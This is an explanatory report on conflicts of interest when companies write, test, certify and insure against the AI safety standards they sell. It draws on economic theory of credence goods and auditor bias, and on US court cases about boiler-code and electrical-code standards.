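# Conflicts of interest in vendors who define and sell the AI safety standards they recommend

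## What is the conflict of interest, and who holds which role?

Companies that sell AI systems, or tests, audits, certificates and insurance for them, often help write the safety standards that buyers and governments use to judge those systems. In 2025, for example, the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a set of safety and security requirements for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). AIUC also runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available, according to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*.

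A vendor is any organisation that sells AI systems, safety tools, testing, audits, certificates or insurance. Vendors have a stake in what a standard requires because its requirements affect which controls other people buy. A control is a measure against a risk, such as an output filter, an access limit or a review procedure.

### Primary and secondary interests

The most widely used account of conflicts of interest comes from medicine. Thompson (1993), in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, separated the primary interest, which a professional's judgment exists to serve, from the secondary interest, something else the professional stands to gain. Spevick (2003), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, quotes his examples of primary interests, a patient's welfare and the validity of research, and of a secondary interest, financial gain. A conflict of interest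 is a set of conditions in which the secondary interest tends to unduly influence judgment about the primary one. For a safety standard, the primary interest is that systems that meet it are safer, and the secondary interest is the revenue from whatever the standard leads people to buy.

The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which builds on Thompson's work, describes a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk of undue influence. On this view, a conflict exists whether or not anyone gives way to it, and pointing one out is a judgment of the situation, not the person in it. The paper also responds to the common defense, "look at my record". Outsiders can rarely establish motives, especially an institution's, and a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. Most people who rely on a decision also can't judge its quality for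 themselves, and the few who can may manage it only after the damage is done. Both points apply to AI. A company that buys a certified agent seldom sees the test logs, and the right pass mark is often a close call on which honest experts disagree.

Secondary interests are mostly legitimate. Policies concentrate on money because it is easier to count and regulate than ambition or the wish for recognition, not because it corrupts more. The committee also distinguished conflicts of interest from conflicts of obligation, in which two primary interests collide. For example, an evaluator who finds a way around a model's safeguards faces a hard choice between the duty to inform the public and the duty not to help attackers, whether or not money is involved.

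AI developers have a conflict of interest even before an outside assessor is involved. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call this conflict structural because a developer pursues capability, speed and market position while also deciding when its own system is too risky to release. They describe pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early.

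### Standards, attestations and the three parties

Most of the vocabulary is older than AI and comes from the testing of ordinary goods. A standard is a written set of requirements for judging a product or an organisation. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, cites a stricter definition that also requires consensus and the approval of a recognised body. It also distinguishes performance standards from design standards. A performance standard for a water pipe gives the pressure that the pipe must withstand, and a manufacturer may use any material that passes. A design standard prescribes copper of a certain gauge and diameter, which benefits companies that sell copper.

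Tests and audits produce evidence about whether a product meets the standard. An attestation is the formal statement that it does, and its name depends on who makes it. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the field, recognises three kinds of party:

- The first party provides the thing under assessment. Its attestation is a declaration.
- The second party has a user's interest in it, as a purchaser does, or a regulator who acts for consumers. ISO/IEC has no special word for a second-party attestation.
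- The third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. Its attestation is a certification, and the document that records it is the certificate.

Accreditation is the next level up, where a third party attests that a certifier, auditor or laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent. The UK's national accreditation service, UKAS, is developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. The hierarchy has to end somewhere, and Carnahan and Phelps note that accreditation bodies declare their own conformity with the rules for accreditors, although peers from similar bodies may also assess them.

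Under these definitions, an outside consultant who works on an AI developer's behalf and under its control is still doing first-party work. ISO/IEC also separates independence, which is freedom from another organisation's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. A certifier can be independent of its client and still want the client's fee next year. The definitions also allow a certifier to write the requirements, since the owner of a certification scheme may itself be an assessor. Carnahan and Phelps describe a separate requirement that should guard against these conflicts, which is that certification decisions be free of commercial and financial pressure.

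People in AI use these words loosely. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, a survey of the field by the advocacy group Fathom, Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN calls audit firms the "second party" and complains that "AI audit" can mean almost anything.

A frontier AI framework is a document in which a developer publishes how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. A compliance audit checks whether the developer follows its framework or the law. An adequacy assessment, which is harder, judges whether the framework would reduce the risk enough if followed. A developer with a weak framework can still pass a compliance audit. An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private body, licensed or approved by a government, that assesses AI developers or their systems.

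### The roles and what they earn

A safety standard creates at least seven kinds of work: writing it, selling controls that satisfy it, testing, certifying, accrediting the certifiers, insuring, and campaigning for law or customers to require it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which no single institution both makes and checks the rules it applies. Present practice is some way from that, and the overlap did not originate with start-ups. The British Standards Institution, the UK's national standards body, also offers a testing service for algorithms and datasets. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) presents this service as an example of emerging good practice.

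Evaluation firms combine roles partly because they have no choice. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that she helps clients define what "good" means "a hundred percent of the time" because clear standards do not exist. The firm then tests the client's system against criteria it helped write. This is close to self-review, or judging work that one designed, advised on or sold.

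Audit firms have a milder conflict of interest. Schellman, which audits companies for AIUC-1, lists independent evidence collection and "certification guidance" among its contributions to the same partnership. Sensiba, another audit firm, calls AIUC-1 the most technically grounded certification for agents in its announcement that it is adding AIUC-1 to its services. Customers also contribute to the standard. The assurance company LRQA lists UiPath and ElevenLabs among the early adopters of AIUC-1, and *AIUC-1 Explained*, by the AI security vendor Mindgard, lists both among the companies that gave technical input.

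Campaigning is the easiest role to overlook because no one is billed for it. Fathom promotes IVOs and is also the source of a 2025 survey, cited by Kalkar and colleagues, in which 67 percent of Americans had a positive impression of the idea. Developers campaign too. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, records OpenAI's support for licensing the most capable future models, along with a warning from the group Engine that mandatory licensing could become a "regulatory moat" around large companies.

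The table lists the usual combinations. Its last column gives the kind of gain each role makes possible. These entries are inferences from the business model, not evidence that a named organisation has acted on the opportunity.

| Organisation | Role | What it can earn from the role |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Write their own frameworks; help to draft standards and codes | Requirements that fit existing products and release plans |
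| | Test their own models | Earlier release and the sales that follow |
| | Campaign for or against licensing | Protection from new entrants, or lower compliance costs |
| Security-tool sellers (Mindgard) | Sell controls and testing tools | Licence and subscription fees |
| | Explain standards or contribute to them | New customers; demand for the controls a standard names |
| Evaluation firms (Humane Intelligence) | Design the test and help to define a pass | Design and consulting fees |
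| | Run the test | Testing fees and repeat business |
| Audit firms (Schellman, Sensiba, LRQA) | Collect evidence and write reports | Recurring audit fees |
| | Guide clients towards a certificate | Advisory fees, or clients for the audit |
| Certification and insurance start-ups (AIUC) | Write the standard and accredit its auditors | A market for the other services, and a say in who may serve it |
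| | Test and certify | Testing and certificate fees |
| | Sell insurance to certificate holders | Insurance income |
| Advocacy groups (Fathom) | Campaign for outside assessment | Influence, recognition and donor support |

Many of the same people write the research literature. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists among its authors staff of AIUC, Fathom, the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research, and the testing company UL Solutions, though they signed as individuals. The paper recommends more auditing, accreditation for auditors and clearer insurance cover for AI. The IVO paper has four authors, two of whom work at Humane Intelligence. It argues that IVOs should examine everyday business uses of AI as well as catastrophic risks, which is the sort of work Humane Intelligence does. But it would also forbid IVOs to sell remedial or advisory services to the companies they evaluate, and it would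 take the choice of evaluator away from those companies. An evaluation firm concerned only with its income would be unlikely to propose either restriction. The authors' affiliations are a reason to check the paper's argument, though it could still be right.

### Why vendors take part

One argument for involving vendors in setting standards is their expertise. People who build and attack AI systems know how they fail, and that knowledge dates quickly. Kalkar and colleagues put the average interval between model releases at the leading laboratories at about two months. *Embodied AI* (2025), a paper on robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, argues that companies can use their technical knowledge to develop and adjust standards that large international bodies might be too slow to enact. The British government acknowledged in September 2025 that technical standards for AI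 were still developing, so it was unclear what standards AI systems and their assessors should meet. By then it had already counted 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market.

Another reason to include developers is that they hold the models, logs and training data. An outsider who tests only the public product can miss what these would reveal. But this access is also a source of the difficulty, because, according to Kalkar and colleagues, control over the information lets developers largely dictate what an evaluation covers, who carries it out and how much of it the public sees.

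Money also matters in a less obvious way, because standards meetings are long and technical and someone has to pay for the experts who attend. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) identifies the limited representation of weaker parties as a problem. It also notes that standards bodies support themselves by charging for access to the standards, so they have a financial interest too. Kalkar and colleagues argue that it is fairer for companies than for taxpayers to fund the assessments, because companies profit from the risks their products create and know the most about them.

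Governments have accepted much of this industry involvement. The EU's AI Act relies on technical standards and codes of practice to turn its general duties into specific ones, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the Act gives industry a substantial part in shaping both. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers it probably impractical and undesirable to exclude everyone with a connection to a developer from assessment work, and recommends disclosing and managing conflicts instead.

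These are good arguments for listening to vendors, but weaker ones for letting vendors decide. Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Public bodies can therefore acquire the skill when developers give them access. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, also distinguish content authority, the power to contribute tasks or data, from framework authority, the power to settle what counts as harm, which measures to use and how to analyse the results. A long list of contributors to a standard therefore doesn't show who sets the criteria. In a 2025 international test of AI agents, for example, Kenya's AI Safety Institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing and annotated data in Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United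 Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing.

The other recurring question is who gets paid when someone meets the standards. A tool seller earns money when a customer installs a control that a standard names, and an insurer earns money when a certificate leads to a policy. Assessors usually work under the issuer-pays model, in which the party being assessed chooses and pays the assessor. Kalkar and colleagues report that the leading AI developers now obtain their outside evaluations this way.

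## How can a seller's incentives distort a safety standard?

A certifier that earns a fee from every client gains when the standard is easy to pass, because more companies will apply and fewer will argue about the result. Other vendors gain from a harder standard. A company that sells output filters benefits if the standard requires them, even if a cheaper control would reduce the same risk. A large AI developer can benefit from requirements that are expensive for everyone if its smaller rivals can't afford them. Commercial influence can make a standard too weak in some clauses and too strict in others.

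### Services that buyers cannot judge

Customers often can't recognise a distorted standard, and so can't avoid it, because a safety assessment is a credence good, a product whose quality buyers cannot judge even after they have paid for it. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the idea in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. According to Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, the problem arises when the seller has expertise that the customer lacks and it is cheaper to get the diagnosis and the service from the same seller, such as a mechanic who both finds the fault and sells the repair. Darby and Karni argued that sellers in such markets tend to prescribe more than customers need, even when the sellers compete.

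Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, describe three ways a seller can cheat a customer. In undertreatment, a mechanic does too little to fix the car. The AI equivalent would be a certificate based on too few tests. In overtreatment, the mechanic replaces parts that were fine, much as a security company might sell a filter to a customer whose agent never handles anything sensitive. In overcharging, the customer pays for work the mechanic didn't do.

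Economists use the term in two senses, according to the same paper. In the first, customers don't know what they need but can tell afterwards whether the problem has gone away. In the second, they know what they want but can't observe whether they got it, as with tuna sold as dolphin-friendly. AI safety has both difficulties. A company that deploys an agent may not know which controls it needs, and a year without an accident doesn't show that the controls work, because perhaps nobody attacked the system.

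A seller's advice is more trustworthy when the seller earns the same whatever it recommends. *Credence Goods*, a set of university lecture slides (Schwarz, 2020), states that equal profit margins remove the reason to mislead customers if they can check which service they received. Suppose a minor repair costs a garage $2 and a major one $6. At prices of $5 and $9, the garage earns $3 either way. At $5 and $11, it earns $2 more on the major repair and has a reason to recommend it. Sellers of AI controls rarely meet this condition, because a filter company profits when a customer buys its filter and earns nothing when the customer restricts what the agent can access.

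Field studies suggest that sellers do respond to such incentives. Chiu and Karni cite one from the Swiss canton of Ticino, where the general population had a third more operations than doctors and their relatives. In another, taxi drivers in Athens took longer detours with passengers who knew less about the best routes. In Chiu and Karni's own model, two suppliers charge the same hourly price and customers can pay for a second opinion. The model has no stable outcome in which both suppliers are honest. They caution that it covers services with queues, such as garages and clinics, and not every credence good. But second opinions matter in AI too, and they are expensive when each new assessor needs its own access to confidential systems.

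Dulleck and colleagues tested possible remedies in a laboratory market with 936 participants. Competition lowered prices but didn't make the market more efficient unless sellers were liable for inadequate service, because sellers without liability often provided too little. Liability had by far the largest effect. The experiment may overstate the benefit of liability, because its rules prevented liable sellers from providing too little. Outside the laboratory, a seller can be held liable only if someone discovers and proves that the service was inadequate. The result on competition is more worrying for AI certification, since it suggests that more certifiers could make certificates cheaper without improving the checks.

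### Choosing the certifier

Competition has a further effect when the party under assessment chooses its assessor. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, analyse this choice as a game with three stages:

1. The sponsor of a product or standard picks a certifier. Some certifiers sympathise more with sponsors, and others care more about users.
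2. The certifier examines the product. It endorses or rejects it, and may also demand changes.
3. Users decide whether to adopt the product.

A tough certifier is less likely to approve a product, but its approval persuades more users. The product's sponsor therefore wants a certifier that is just tough enough to convince them. Sponsors of more attractive products choose friendlier certifiers and make fewer concessions, because their users need less persuasion. If the same holds for AI, the developer of a very popular model could manage with a friendlier assessor than an unknown start-up could.

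A good product can therefore have a friendly certifier. In *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, Chiao, Lerner and Tirole compared the procedures of real standards bodies and found that higher-quality standards tended to come from bodies friendlier to sponsors, as Lerner and Tirole's model predicts. Lerner and Tirole also conclude that regulation can't improve on private choices when a product is mildly attractive, and that partial regulation makes matters worse when the product is very attractive. But users in their model decide whether to adopt a product based on its value to themselves. If an AI system helps someone attack a power grid, many of the victims will never have chosen the system or seen its certificate.

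Shopping among assessors can mislead people even when every assessor is honest. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) argues that an issuer that collects several honest credit ratings and publishes only the best one gives investors too favorable a picture, and that the distortion grows with the complexity of the asset because honest raters disagree more about complex assets. Suppose an honest assessor has a 10 percent chance of passing an unsafe AI system by mistake. If a developer consults three assessors whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes it is about 27 percent.

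To shop for a favorable opinion, a developer must also be able to keep the bad ones private. Developers' control over outside evaluations makes this easier, and Brundage and colleagues add that the public rarely sees the terms of the contracts that give assessors deep access. These conditions favor shopping, but they don't show how often it happens.

### Moral and commercial allies

A standard might be too weak because its seller wants it to be easy to pass, but companies sometimes campaign for strict standards for a different reason. Bruce Yandle, an American economist, joined the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He expected companies to oppose costly rules, but found that some were afraid he would get rid of the rules.

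Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) starts from laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws for moral reasons. Bootleggers support them because they remove the legal competition for a day. The Baptists give politicians a public reason to act, and the bootleggers can supply resources politicians need to win elections. Regulators are content because the law is easy to administer. The two groups don't have to meet or make any agreement, and the Baptists may be right about alcohol.

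According to Yandle, companies want regulators to protect them from competition, new technology and losses. His oldest example is the thirteenth-century London weavers, who obtained a provision in Magna Carta requiring all cloth woven in the realm to have the dimensions of London cloth. The equivalent in AI would be a design standard that matches one vendor's safety control.

Regulators can produce this kind of requirement without any lobbying. Yandle pointed out that simple, uniform rules are easier to enforce and give regulators fewer chances to make a mistake. American petrochemical plants, for example, had to cut emissions by the same percentage at every stack, although a target for the whole plant would have achieved the same reduction at much lower cost. Checking that an AI agent has an output filter is likewise easier than measuring how often the agent causes harm. A company that sells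 filters can therefore gain a great deal when regulators prefer requirements that are easy to check.

A standard with fixed compliance costs can benefit large incumbents. Suppose compliance costs every developer $2 million a year, regardless of size. That is 0.02 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales and 20 percent for one with $10 million. If several small companies leave the market and their customers bring the large company $5 million in extra profit, it gains $3 million after paying for compliance. This advantage shrinks if the cost rises with company size or the rules exempt small developers.

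The bootleggers-and-Baptists theory is easy to overuse, because almost any requirement benefits somebody. Yandle himself called it "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999). Finding that a company profits from an AI safety rule shows little beyond why the company might support it. It is more useful to ask whether the rule sets a level of performance or prescribes one vendor's design.

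### Bias without intent

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that unconscious bias is probably much more common than deliberate corruption. In the process they call moral seduction, people with a stake in a conclusion focus on evidence that supports it and examine contrary evidence more harshly. People are also readier to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. This matters for auditors, who usually judge accounts that the client has already prepared.

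The bias can then grow each year. In the paper's example, an auditor lets a client keep an accounting practice that is barely within the rules. The next year the client goes slightly beyond them, and the auditor allows that too, because objecting would mean questioning the earlier decision. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation, hoping the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth year, the auditor and client are covering up the violation together.

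*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that key commitments in these frameworks may be subjective or open to interpretation, which could set a low bar for certifying a company as safe. A reviewer who accepts a generous reading of "adequate safeguards" for one model will find it awkward to reject that reading for the next.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested part of this theory on 139 professional auditors from one of the largest American accounting firms. Each read five ambiguous cases. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Those in the company's role approved its accounting 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those in the investor's role, a statistically significant difference. They also tended to value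 the company more favourably, but this effect was smaller and not statistically significant. The auditors had reason to be careful, because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after the Enron scandal, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

In a second experiment, 112 people played buyers, sellers and their advisers in the sale of a company that a panel of professors had valued at $14 million. The advisers also gave a private estimate and earned a bonus if it was close to the professors' figure. Sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers put it at $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers believed that their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.13 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

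The researchers also varied the advisers' pay. Some received a fixed fee, some a share of the client's result and some the hope of future business, but the type of pay made no significant difference to their private estimates. With only 56 advisers, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, so it doesn't show that money is harmless. But it suggests that working for one side is enough to bias a judgment, so an AI evaluator on a fixed fee could still come to see a system as its developer does.

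Bias of this kind leaves little evidence. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission considered stricter rules for auditors in 2000, its commissioners looked for a memo or email proving corruption. Industry representatives replied that nobody had shown that consulting work had tainted a single audit. In their 2006 paper, Moore and colleagues compare demanding such proof to demanding proof that smoking caused one particular smoker's cancer. They also concede that research on consulting fees is divided and that only indirect evidence suggests a client's power to dismiss its auditor lowers audit quality.

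### When a false pass pays

A simple formula shows how the pressures on an auditor combine. Suppose that an auditor has found a serious problem and can either report it or issue a false pass. The false pass pays when

R × Δq > p × D

where

- R is the value today of the future fees that the client would bring if it renewed,
- Δq is the fall in the chance of renewal after a bad report,
- p is the chance that someone exposes the false pass, and
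- D is the auditor's loss if that happens.

Let q be the chance of renewal after a pass. A false pass is worth R × q in expected fees, minus p × D for the risk of exposure. An honest report is worth R × (q − Δq). The difference is R × Δq − p × D, and the seller can expect to earn more from the false pass whenever this is positive.

As a hypothetical example, let R be $600,000, Δq 0.4 and D $3 million. The auditor then gains $240,000 in expected fees from a false pass. If the chance of exposure is 5 percent, the expected cost is $150,000, so the auditor profits from the false pass. At 10 percent, the expected cost rises to $300,000 and the auditor would lose money by giving it. The auditor breaks even at 8 percent.

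A delay before exposure also makes a false pass more attractive. If exposure comes five years later and the auditor discounts future money at 10 percent a year, the $3 million loss is worth about $1.86 million today. A 10 percent chance of exposure then has an expected cost of only about $186,000, and the false pass is profitable again. Moore and colleagues add a psychological reason to expect false passes, which is that people tend to risk a larger loss later rather than accept a certain one now.

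Each term has a counterpart in AI. R need not be money. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that auditors may also depend on a laboratory for voluntary access to data or models for their research, so a non-profit evaluator that charges nothing can still have a lot to lose from an unfavourable report. Δq depends on who chooses the auditor, and it falls towards zero if a regulator assigns one, as researchers arranged for pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. D has a ceiling, because a start-up worth $3 million can't lose much more than that, however much damage the system does. An insurer that must pay the claims may have more at stake.

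The incentive reverses if the auditor also sells repairs. Suppose it expects $300,000 in profit from fixing whatever it reports. A bad report would then earn it more than the $240,000 it risks losing, so it gains by reporting faults, including ones that don't exist. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* warns of both false passes and false failures, and advises companies to choose reviewers who sell them no other services.

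The formula leaves out conscience and professional pride, which often decide what an auditor does. It also treats the auditor as one person, but in a large firm, one partner's career may depend mostly on a client that brings in little of the firm's revenue. Finally, it assumes a deliberate choice, so raising p or D will deter a cheat more reliably than it will correct an auditor who sincerely believes the system is safe.

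### When reputation keeps a certifier honest

Certifiers have a good reply to much of this, which is that they need to protect their reputations. A certificate is worth paying for only while buyers believe it, so a certifier that passes everyone would soon lose its clients. In the formula, reputation raises D. A certifier with 40 clients like the one in the example has $24 million of future fees to protect. If a scandal would drive all of them away, a false pass is profitable only if the chance of exposure is below 1 percent. By this argument, large certifiers should resist pressure better than small ones, although the studies of accounting firms that Moore and colleagues reviewed in 2006 were inconclusive.

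Reputation can keep a certifier careful only if failures are visible and people can trace them to the certifier. Failures must also be frequent enough for people to tell a careful certifier from a lucky one.

*The Economics of Credence Goods* offers some evidence on how reputation works when buyers can't always tell what they have received. In its experiment, customers could recognise a seller they had used before, but reputation had little influence on efficiency. The paper contrasts this with earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran on goods whose quality buyers discover after purchase. In those experiments, reputation improved the market, even when buyers knew only how a seller had treated them personally.

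*Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms* (2026) describes the same limit mathematically. In its model of an online market, sellers can grade their own goods, pay a third party to grade them or make no claim. A seller caught making a false claim is penalized in proportion to its reputation. The basic model assumes that buyers catch every false claim. If they catch only one in ten, a given reputation can guarantee honesty only for goods worth a tenth as much. The model also assumes that bad goods never pass third-party grading, so it can't explain what keeps the grader honest.

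Privacy seals can mislead website visitors, who cannot see how a site handles their data. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) cites a 2009 study by Edelman of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices. The study found that sites with TRUSTe's certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. The 2025 paper describes this as adverse selection, in which the sites with the most to hide have the strongest reason to obtain a seal, and warns that certificates for AI agents could have the same problem.

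Concern for reputation can even make an expert's judgment worse. Schwarz's slides explain a result by Ely and Välimäki in which some experts always prescribe the major treatment. Honest experts then avoid prescribing it, even to patients who need it, because they don't want to be mistaken for the bad ones. Patients foresee this and stay away. A certifier worried about looking lenient might similarly fail systems that deserve to pass.

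Everyday AI failures meet the conditions reasonably well. If a certified customer-service agent keeps inventing refund policies or revealing other people's orders, customers will notice within weeks, and competitors will ask who certified it. Reputation should offer some protection, provided the certificate covered that behaviour.

Severe AI failures can be hard to detect or to trace to a careless certifier. Some stay hidden, such as when a capable intruder steals a model or a model helps with a weapon that nobody has used yet. Others are obvious but hard to trace because the developer, the company that deployed the system and the attacker all contributed. The system may also have changed since the assessment. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, so a careless certifier could plausibly blame a failure on later changes.

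Frequency is probably the hardest condition to meet. Suppose two certifiers each certify 50 systems. Each system has a 0.1 percent chance of a severe failure each year if the careful certifier passed it, and a 1 percent chance if the careless one did. After a year, the careless certifier has about a 60 percent chance of still having a clean record, compared with 95 percent for the careful one. After five years, the chances are about 8 and 78 percent, so buyers can begin to use the records to tell the two apart, but only because severe failures have happened. By then, both certifiers will have changed their methods many times to keep up with new models, so their old records will be a weak guide to their current work.

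Reputation could work better if more false passes were exposed before anyone came to harm. Outside researchers can help by attacking certified systems and publishing what they find, and a second auditor can repeat a sample of the first one's work. Brundage and colleagues propose that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public analyses of the quality of audits and auditors. However, some of these funders have their own interests in the results.

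## What happened when sellers shaped safety standards in other industries?

Older industries offer evidence of what sellers do when they can influence a standard or certificate. The best-documented cases come from lawsuits, government investigations and a financial crash, so they overrepresent scandals. They can't show how common the problem is, but they show in detail how it happened.

### The boiler code

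A boiler that runs low on water can overheat and explode. The boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) required every heating boiler to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water falls to the lowest visible part of the gauge. ASME is a non-profit and its codes are only advisory, but 46 US states had adopted this one. A device that did not meet the code was very hard to sell. A dispute over one of these fuel cutoffs reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982).

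McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the market for boiler fuel cutoffs for decades with a float-based device. A newer rival, Hydrolevel, sold a fixed probe. Water in a boiler surges and bubbles, so the probe had a short time delay to avoid shutting the boiler down at every dip in the water level. In early 1971 an important M&M customer, Brooklyn Union Gas, switched to Hydrolevel.

John James, a vice president of M&M, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that wrote and interpreted this part of the code. The subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, was an executive at the boiler insurer Hartford. The conglomerate ITT held a controlling interest in Hartford and acquired M&M within the year. The scheme had five steps:

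1. James, Hardin and other M&M officials met and decided to ask ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code. James and Hardin helped draft the letter so that the answer would be no.
2. Another M&M vice president sent the letter, and ASME's staff forwarded it to Hardin, as they routinely did with such questions.
3. Hardin treated his answer as "unofficial", which allowed him to reply without consulting the rest of the subcommittee. He wrote that a time delay would leave no assurance that the water would stay above a dangerous level.
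4. An ASME employee signed the answer without checking it and sent it out on ASME stationery.
5. M&M's sales staff told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

Hardin's reasoning was faulty, because a probe with a time delay can still cut off the fuel in time if it is mounted high enough. Hydrolevel complained, and in June 1972 an ASME committee wrote that the code did not prohibit time delays. But James, by then the subcommittee's chairman, had suggested a warning about them. The committee included it, and customers stayed wary. After the *Wall Street Journal* covered the story in 1974, ASME investigated, failed to discover James's part in the original letter and concluded that its officials had acted properly. His role became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel then sued. Before the trial began, it had sold everything it owned, except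 the lawsuit, for salvage value.

M&M and Hartford settled for $725,000 and $75,000. ASME lost at trial, and the court ordered it to pay $7.5 million. An appeals court found the damages excessive and sent them back for recalculation, but the Supreme Court upheld ASME's liability six to three. The evidence included a 1973 memo in which an M&M executive recommended keeping James on, citing his "skill in influencing the various code making bodies". The executive called this a planned strategy and pointed to M&M's market share of more than 70 percent.

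M&M needed only an authoritative interpretation of the code, not a change to its text. AI standards also leave a lot to interpretation. If a standard requires "adequate" testing before an agent is deployed, whoever answers companies' questions about that word can rule out a rival's method in a two-paragraph email. ASME's later remedy would suit AI too. It began publishing all written technical inquiries with its answers, and the extra scrutiny led it to correct a few of those answers.

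But an engineer could refute Hardin's reading of the boiler standard with a sketch of a boiler. There is no such simple way to show whether one method of attacking an AI system is as good a test as another, so a slanted reading of an AI standard would be harder to expose. The case also provides little evidence about weak standards, because the Court described how Hydrolevel lost its business but no boiler that became more dangerous as a result.

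### The vote on plastic conduit

In 1980 almost all electrical conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls and floors, was steel. Indian Head made a plastic version and asked the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private body with more than 31,500 members, to approve it in the National Electrical Code. Many state and local governments copied this code into law with little or no change, and many insurers refused to cover buildings that departed from it.

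An expert panel of the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) approved the proposal to allow plastic conduit, which then needed a simple majority of the members present at the 1980 annual meeting. Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies to pack the meeting, according to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). They recruited 230 people to join the NFPA and vote against the proposal, and spent more than $100,000 on their fees and expenses. Allied alone recruited 155 of them, including sales agents, employees from divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how and when to vote. None of the recruits spoke to explain their opposition. The proposal lost 394 to 390.

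The NFPA's board rejected Indian Head's appeal because the steel companies had got around the rules without breaking them. A jury also found that Allied had broken no rules and had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. This belief had some scientific basis, since burning plastic conduit might release toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. But the jury found that Allied had subverted the NFPA's process and unreasonably restrained trade. It awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples to $11.4 million. The 1984 edition of the code allowed plastic conduit in buildings of fewer than three stories, a compromise that fits the concern about high-rises.

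In Yandle's story the bootleggers and the Baptists were different people, but Allied played both roles. The same is likely in AI. A developer that campaigns for limits on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may sincerely fear misuse and also want less competition. Evidence of one motive doesn't rule out the other, so it is more useful to look at the company's tactics.

Allied's method worked because anyone willing to pay the fees could join the NFPA and vote, an openness that is normally a virtue. A start-up that owns its standard, as AIUC does, can set the requirements without a vote, so its rivals cannot pack a meeting to change them. The risk is greater in open committees and public consultations, where a company could get a similar result less conspicuously by paying for more experts to attend than anyone else can afford.

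### Abuse of process and influence over content

ASME argued that it shouldn't have to pay for a scheme that it had neither approved nor profited from. The Supreme Court held that a standards body, even a non-profit one, is liable under antitrust law when its officials act with apparent authority, which means that outsiders can reasonably take them to speak for it. Hardin's answer hurt Hydrolevel because it had ASME's reputation behind it, and only ASME could supervise all its volunteers. If ignorance were a defense, a standards body could reduce its liability by supervising its volunteers less.

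Allied instead argued that packing the meeting was a form of lobbying, because legislatures routinely adopted the code. American law generally protects companies that jointly lobby the government, even for rules that would harm their competitors. The trial judge agreed with Allied and overturned the jury's verdict, but an appeals court reversed that ruling and the Supreme Court sided with Indian Head by seven votes to two. The Court reasoned that no government had given the NFPA any official authority and that people with a financial interest in restricting competition took part in its decisions. Following the NFPA's rules did not protect Allied either, because an association's rules might fail to keep such interests from biasing its standards.

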